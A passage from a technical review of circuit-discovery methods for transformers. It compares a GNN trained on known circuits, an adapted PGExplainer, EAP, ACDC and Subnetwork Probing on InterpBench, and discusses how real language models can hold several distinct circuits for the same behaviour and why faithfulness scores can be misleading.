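Interactions occur in real language models. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name in the IOI task, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) found that patching the main heads alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When other heads were also stopped from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60. The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads together without a GNN, so interactions alone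 are not a reason to prefer a GNN, though they are a reason to stop scoring components one at a time.

### A GNN trained on known circuits

Tan and colleagues' method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains one GNN on transformers whose circuits are known, then applies it to new ones. Like Gem, it is an amortized explainer.

The GNN receives six lists of numbers for each edge. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has one number. The sending component has an activation of 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the weights along the edge multiply each activation by 3, so the messages are 6 and 1.5. If the error falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in the receiver's input, the gradient is −0.2 at the receiving end and −0.6 at the sending end. The six features are 2, 0.5, 6, 1.5, −0.2 and −0.6.

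These features are enough to compute EAP's estimate, which for this edge is (1.5 − 6) × −0.2 = 0.9. A network could therefore learn to reproduce EAP's scores without message passing. The products −0.2 × 6 and −0.6 × 2 are both −1.2. This value stays the same under changes of coordinates that don't affect what the transformer computes, but the GNN has to learn to use it. In practice the lists are longer and their lengths vary between transformers, so a small attention network condenses each list to a fixed length, which lets one GNN process them all.

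GNNs normally update nodes, but a circuit is a set of edges. GCL therefore converts the computation graph into its line graph, in which every original edge becomes a node. Two of these new nodes are linked if one edge ends at the component where the other begins. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C feeds into the output. The line graph links both A→C and B→C to C→output. A→C and B→C meet at C and may interact, but the line graph doesn't link them directly. The GNN passes messages in both directions along each link, so information from one reaches the other in two rounds, through C→output.

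The GNN processes every token position in every pair of prompts separately. It then pools the results for each edge, first over positions and then over prompt pairs, so that their order doesn't matter. A final layer turns the pooled results into a probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. Training compares these probabilities with the known circuit and gives extra weight to the circuit's edges, because they are rare. If 10 of 110 edges belong to the circuit, each of those 10 counts ten times as much as an edge outside the circuit.

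### PGExplainer without a GNN

In the adapted PGExplainer, the target model is a transformer and the explainer is a small perceptron, so the method involves no GNN. The original method's perceptron scores each edge from the target GNN's representations of its endpoints, while Tan and colleagues' version scores each edge of the computation graph from fixed features of the weights along that edge.

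The scores determine a random mask, and the transformer runs with corrupted messages on the masked edges. Training adjusts the perceptron to keep the transformer's output close to its output on the clean prompt. Unlike GCL, this training requires no known circuit. However, Tan and colleagues chose among 18 settings by checking which worked best on known circuits, so a user without any could not choose settings this way.

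PGExplainer was fast because it trained one perceptron and reused it. The adaptation also loses this advantage, because it needs a new perceptron for each combination of transformer and task.

### Training a transformer to use a planted circuit

Both methods need transformers with known circuits, if only for testing. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, created 86 of them, nearly all from short programs. They started from a transformer compiled with Tracr, whose weights are mostly zero, and trained a new transformer to work the same way with more natural weights.

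During training, Gupta and colleagues run the compiled transformer and the new one on the same input, but replace a component's activation in each with its value from another input. The new transformer must respond exactly as the compiled one does. Components outside the planned circuit could still contribute to the answer, so they also replace the activations of those components and penalise any change in the output. They train each of their 16 main models until it passes both tests on every validation example.

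This largely answers the objection that a GNN may ignore a shape planted in its data, because the training forces the model to use the planted circuit. However, when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuits did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The transformers are also very small, and each performs only one task.

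Tan and colleagues started with 84 of these cases and tried to make 30 more from another collection of programs, of which 8 passed their checks. They then excluded 48 cases whose circuits duplicated those of other cases, and 3 for other reasons. That left 25 cases for training and 16 for the final test, with no closely related cases across the two sets. The test was also demanding because its largest graph had 1,520 edges, while the largest training graph had 262.

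### Results on 16 unseen cases

The GNN had a median edge AUROC of 0.946, and the middle half of the cases fell between 0.841 and 0.980. The adapted PGExplainer scored 0.950, and EAP-IG scored highest. Removing all message passing from the GNN but keeping its features lowered its median to 0.926.

That drop of 0.020 is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.014. The full set of experiments is more convincing. Tan and colleagues tried 18 designs with and without message passing, and the median was higher with it in 14, equal in one and lower in three. On the original computation graph, letting every component exchange messages with every other usually did worse than following the real connections, so those connections seem to contain useful information.

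The GNN may be learning something simpler than interactions between edges, such as that an edge is more likely to belong to a circuit if the edges before and after it do too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the effect of one component depends on the rest of the model. This dependence was practically zero in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository, though the retrained transformers could behave differently.

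AUROC also makes the results look better than they are. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to a circuit no larger than the planted one, the GNN's median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. Without message passing, these fell to 0.381 and 0.300, a much larger drop than in AUROC.

A method can have high AUROC but modest recall because circuits are sparse. The median planted circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, or 15 in a graph of 262. Suppose a method ranks 7 of those 15 first, then 25 edges from outside the circuit, then the other 8, and then everything else. Only 8 × 25 = 200 of the 15 × 247 = 3,705 pairs of circuit and non-circuit edges are in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.946. But the top 15 edges include only 7 from the circuit, so recall is 0.47. AUROC is high mostly because the method ranks circuit edges above the many obviously irrelevant ones.

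The ranking of methods also depends on how AUROC is computed. Tan and colleagues used circuits of ten fixed sizes for their main results, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. These sizes are coarse for small graphs, where 0.1% is less than one edge, and the jump from 20% to 50% hides the order of the edges ranked in between. The AUROC column in the next table uses all available cut-offs. The table's last column gives the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's across the ten sizes, where 0 is perfect. The other columns are medians.

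| Method | AUROC, all cut-offs | Precision | Recall | Distance from the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| GNN without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.190 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| Subnetwork Probing, by edge | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |

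When all cut-offs are used, ACDC moves into first place and PGExplainer falls well behind the GNN. Message passing appears to matter far more than it does at the fixed sizes: the GNN scores 0.945 with it and 0.858 without it, although cross-validation selected a different GNN design for this comparison. Tan and colleagues prefer the fixed sizes because they are the same for every method, whereas ACDC and Subnetwork Probing provide at most 16 cut-offs of their own.

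By either measure, EAP is still a better tool than the GNN. It needs no training, has better precision and recall, and is no slower, since the GNN's features require about as much computation on the target model as EAP's scores do. GCL does have an advantage over ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, which need a long series of steps for every new case.

### Language models without one true circuit

A GNN that learns from known circuits has no training labels in real language models, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate circuit in some very small networks and found multiple circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour without error.

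Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two largely different circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2. They found the second by searching again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one in every test. One circuit had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. They shared 96, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 edges.

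The number of acceptable circuits depends partly on how strict the test is. Choosing the more likely of two names is a loose criterion. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the answer right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% under the loose criterion and 34% under the strict one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident.

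Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five language models. Some came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

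They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Keeping every outgoing edge of each chosen component, instead of only the edges in the circuit, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

These findings are a problem for supervised learning. A GNN trained on one of Chen and colleagues' two circuits would be penalised for nearly every edge if it identified the other. Ordinary language models also have normalisation layers, which make the effect of an edge depend on the input, but the transformers in Tan and colleagues' experiments do not. Even GPT-2's graph has about 20 times as many edges as the largest one they tested.

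Other methods that learn across cases train on model behaviour, so they don't need known circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to remove edges, rewarding it when it preserves the model's behaviour. After training on twelve tasks, the program found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training, though brief extra training made most of them more faithful. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns to convert the importance scores of one language model's components into scores for another model. Neither method uses a GNN, but Tan and colleagues suggest that GCL might improve if it learned from behaviour as well as from known circuits.

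### Keeping the behaviour but missing the circuit

Checking whether a circuit behaves like the full model is an imperfect substitute for comparing its edges with a known circuit. In Tan and colleagues' results, Subnetwork Probing and the GNN recovered about the same share of the planted edges, but Subnetwork Probing's circuits behaved far more like the full model. This is unsurprising, because Subnetwork Probing learns to preserve behaviour, while the GNN learns to match edges.

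The two goals can conflict. For example, a planted circuit might include an edge that carries the number of words in the prompt. If the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of words, the edge carries the same message in both, and replacing one message with the other changes nothing. A method that learns only from behaviour therefore gets no signal to keep the edge.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested EAP-IG on ten InterpBench transformers, keeping its circuits the same size as the planted ones. EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the transformer's answers more often than the planted circuit did on nine of the ten, and equally often on the other. A benchmark that scored only behaviour would therefore have ranked the planted circuit, which is known to be correct, below EAP-IG's on those nine.

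The main experiment compared a standard faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, with how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts or, for one task, a correct answer. Four search methods found the circuits in pretrained language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts.

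Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of one to two percentage points. But they became serious when Geng and colleagues computed the faithfulness score by replacing the removed messages with zeros. On a year-completion task, with circuits they had edited from a published one, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. They judged which circuit was better by its behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a circuit with fewer of the true edges gets the higher faithfulness score.

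Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced messages, which give the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original messages, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking and did so again on new prompts. So even replacement messages from real prompts can cause the out-of-distribution problem that critics found in tests of GNN explainers.
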